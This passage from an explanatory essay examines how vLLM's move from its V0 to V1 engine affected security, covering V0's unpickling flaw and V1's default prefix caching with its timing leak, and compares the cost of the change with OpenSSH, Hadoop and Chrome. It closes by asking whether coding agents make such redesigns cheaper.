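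The two engines were therefore available side by side for about eight months. The test version processed up to 1.7 times as much work as V0 in the same time, and users' programs could call it in the same way. But it lacked many features, including structured output, performance metrics and LoRA, a method of adding small customisations to a model. It didn't support embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search, and it ran only on fairly recent NVIDIA GPUs. In *vLLM V1 Meets AMD Instinct GPUs*, Jung, Lee and Luo (2025) announced support for AMD's GPUs in July, several months after V1 had become the default.

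These gaps also affected security. The test version of V1 didn't yet support pipeline parallelism, which puts different layers of a model on different GPUs, often on several machines, so operators who needed it had to stay with V0. V0 had the flaw in unpickling data sent between machines, which the maintainers later declined to fix. When a project replaces an old design instead of fixing it, the people with the most unusual set-ups may have to use the insecure version for longest.

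V1 had mixed effects on isolation. It runs the engine in a separate process, which Red Hat (2025) presents as a performance improvement, but this also keeps the engine's memory apart from the code that reads images from untrusted users.

Another speed improvement weakened isolation. V0 left prefix caching off by default because it could slow the server down when few prompts matched. In V1 the developers cut that slowdown to less than 1%, even when nothing matched, and turned caching on by default. An operator who served several customers and upgraded with the default settings would have started sharing one cache among them, exposing them to its timing leak. If the maintainers had made separating customers a goal of the redesign, they could have required a salt from the start. Requiring one now would change a default that people rely on.

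vLLM's maintainers did handle the move itself well. They let users return to V0 with one setting and asked those who did so to explain why, which told them what was still missing. Under vLLM's deprecation policy, a feature first produces warnings, then stays off unless the user turns it back on, and only then disappears. The same stages would suit the removal of an insecure default.

### Do coding agents make it cheaper to leave?

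Coding agents can now write and test large amounts of code, so the number of lines in a retrofit matters less than it did. Developers changed OpenSSH, Hadoop and Chrome before such agents existed, but the records of those changes show which work an agent could have reduced.

| Change | Writing the code | Running it | Moving people to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH | About 950 lines changed and 3,000 added | No significant slowdown | On by default, later mandatory |
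| Hadoop | Eight developers, about six months | Target of at most 3% slower | Optional, and operators must set up Kerberos |
| Chrome | About 350 contributors, five years | 9% to 13% more memory | Gradual release, with changes to extensions and some websites |
| vLLM V1 | About three months from first code to test version | Up to 1.7 times the output | Both engines available for about eight months |

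Agents could probably have saved the most time on Chrome. Updating one feature after another to work across processes is repetitive, and existing tests can show whether each feature still works. vLLM's maintainers faced a similar job when they added the V0 features that V1 lacked.

Ordinary tests are much less useful for checking the new boundary. OpenSSL's encryption function gives the right answer to every honest caller, so a port that passed all its tests could still let an attacker extract the key. An agent that reproduces a program's behaviour may also reproduce its assumptions about who can be trusted, as people did when they copied vLLM's unsafe message code into SGLang. Developers should give the agent tests in which one side of the boundary is hostile. Agents could help write these tests, and tools like ConfFuzz could supply many of them.

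Somebody also has to decide what each part of the program may do. In their survey, Lefeuvre and colleagues found that tools which divide programs automatically save effort but weaken security, because they don't account for what the data mean. A language model can read comments and documentation, so it may do better than these older tools. It could still give a part too much access, and the program would work normally until someone attacked it.

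Users may still have to do migration work once the new code is ready. NEAR AI released the rebuilt IronClaw only about four months after it had announced user isolation in the old one, but existing users couldn't upgrade directly. Fast rewriting can add to this work if users have to move to a new design every few months.

Finding problems through real use also takes time. Chrome's developers first isolated extension pages, which affected about 1% of page loads, then let companies choose sites to isolate, and then turned on the full system for a growing share of users. Companies that tried the optional version reported at least 24 problems. An agent can fix such problems quickly once someone reports them, but it can't test internal websites or private vLLM and OpenClaw plug-ins that it can't access. For public plug-ins, an agent could prepare the necessary changes and send them to the authors,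 who would still have to review and release them.

Cheaper programming should save the most on small agent runtimes such as Nanobot. A team could write a replacement with better boundaries and put most of its effort into checking them. An inference server, by contrast, depends on GPU code and support for many models, and vLLM's developers kept both when they replaced the engine around them. Cheaper programming does not change the hardware cost of private servers.
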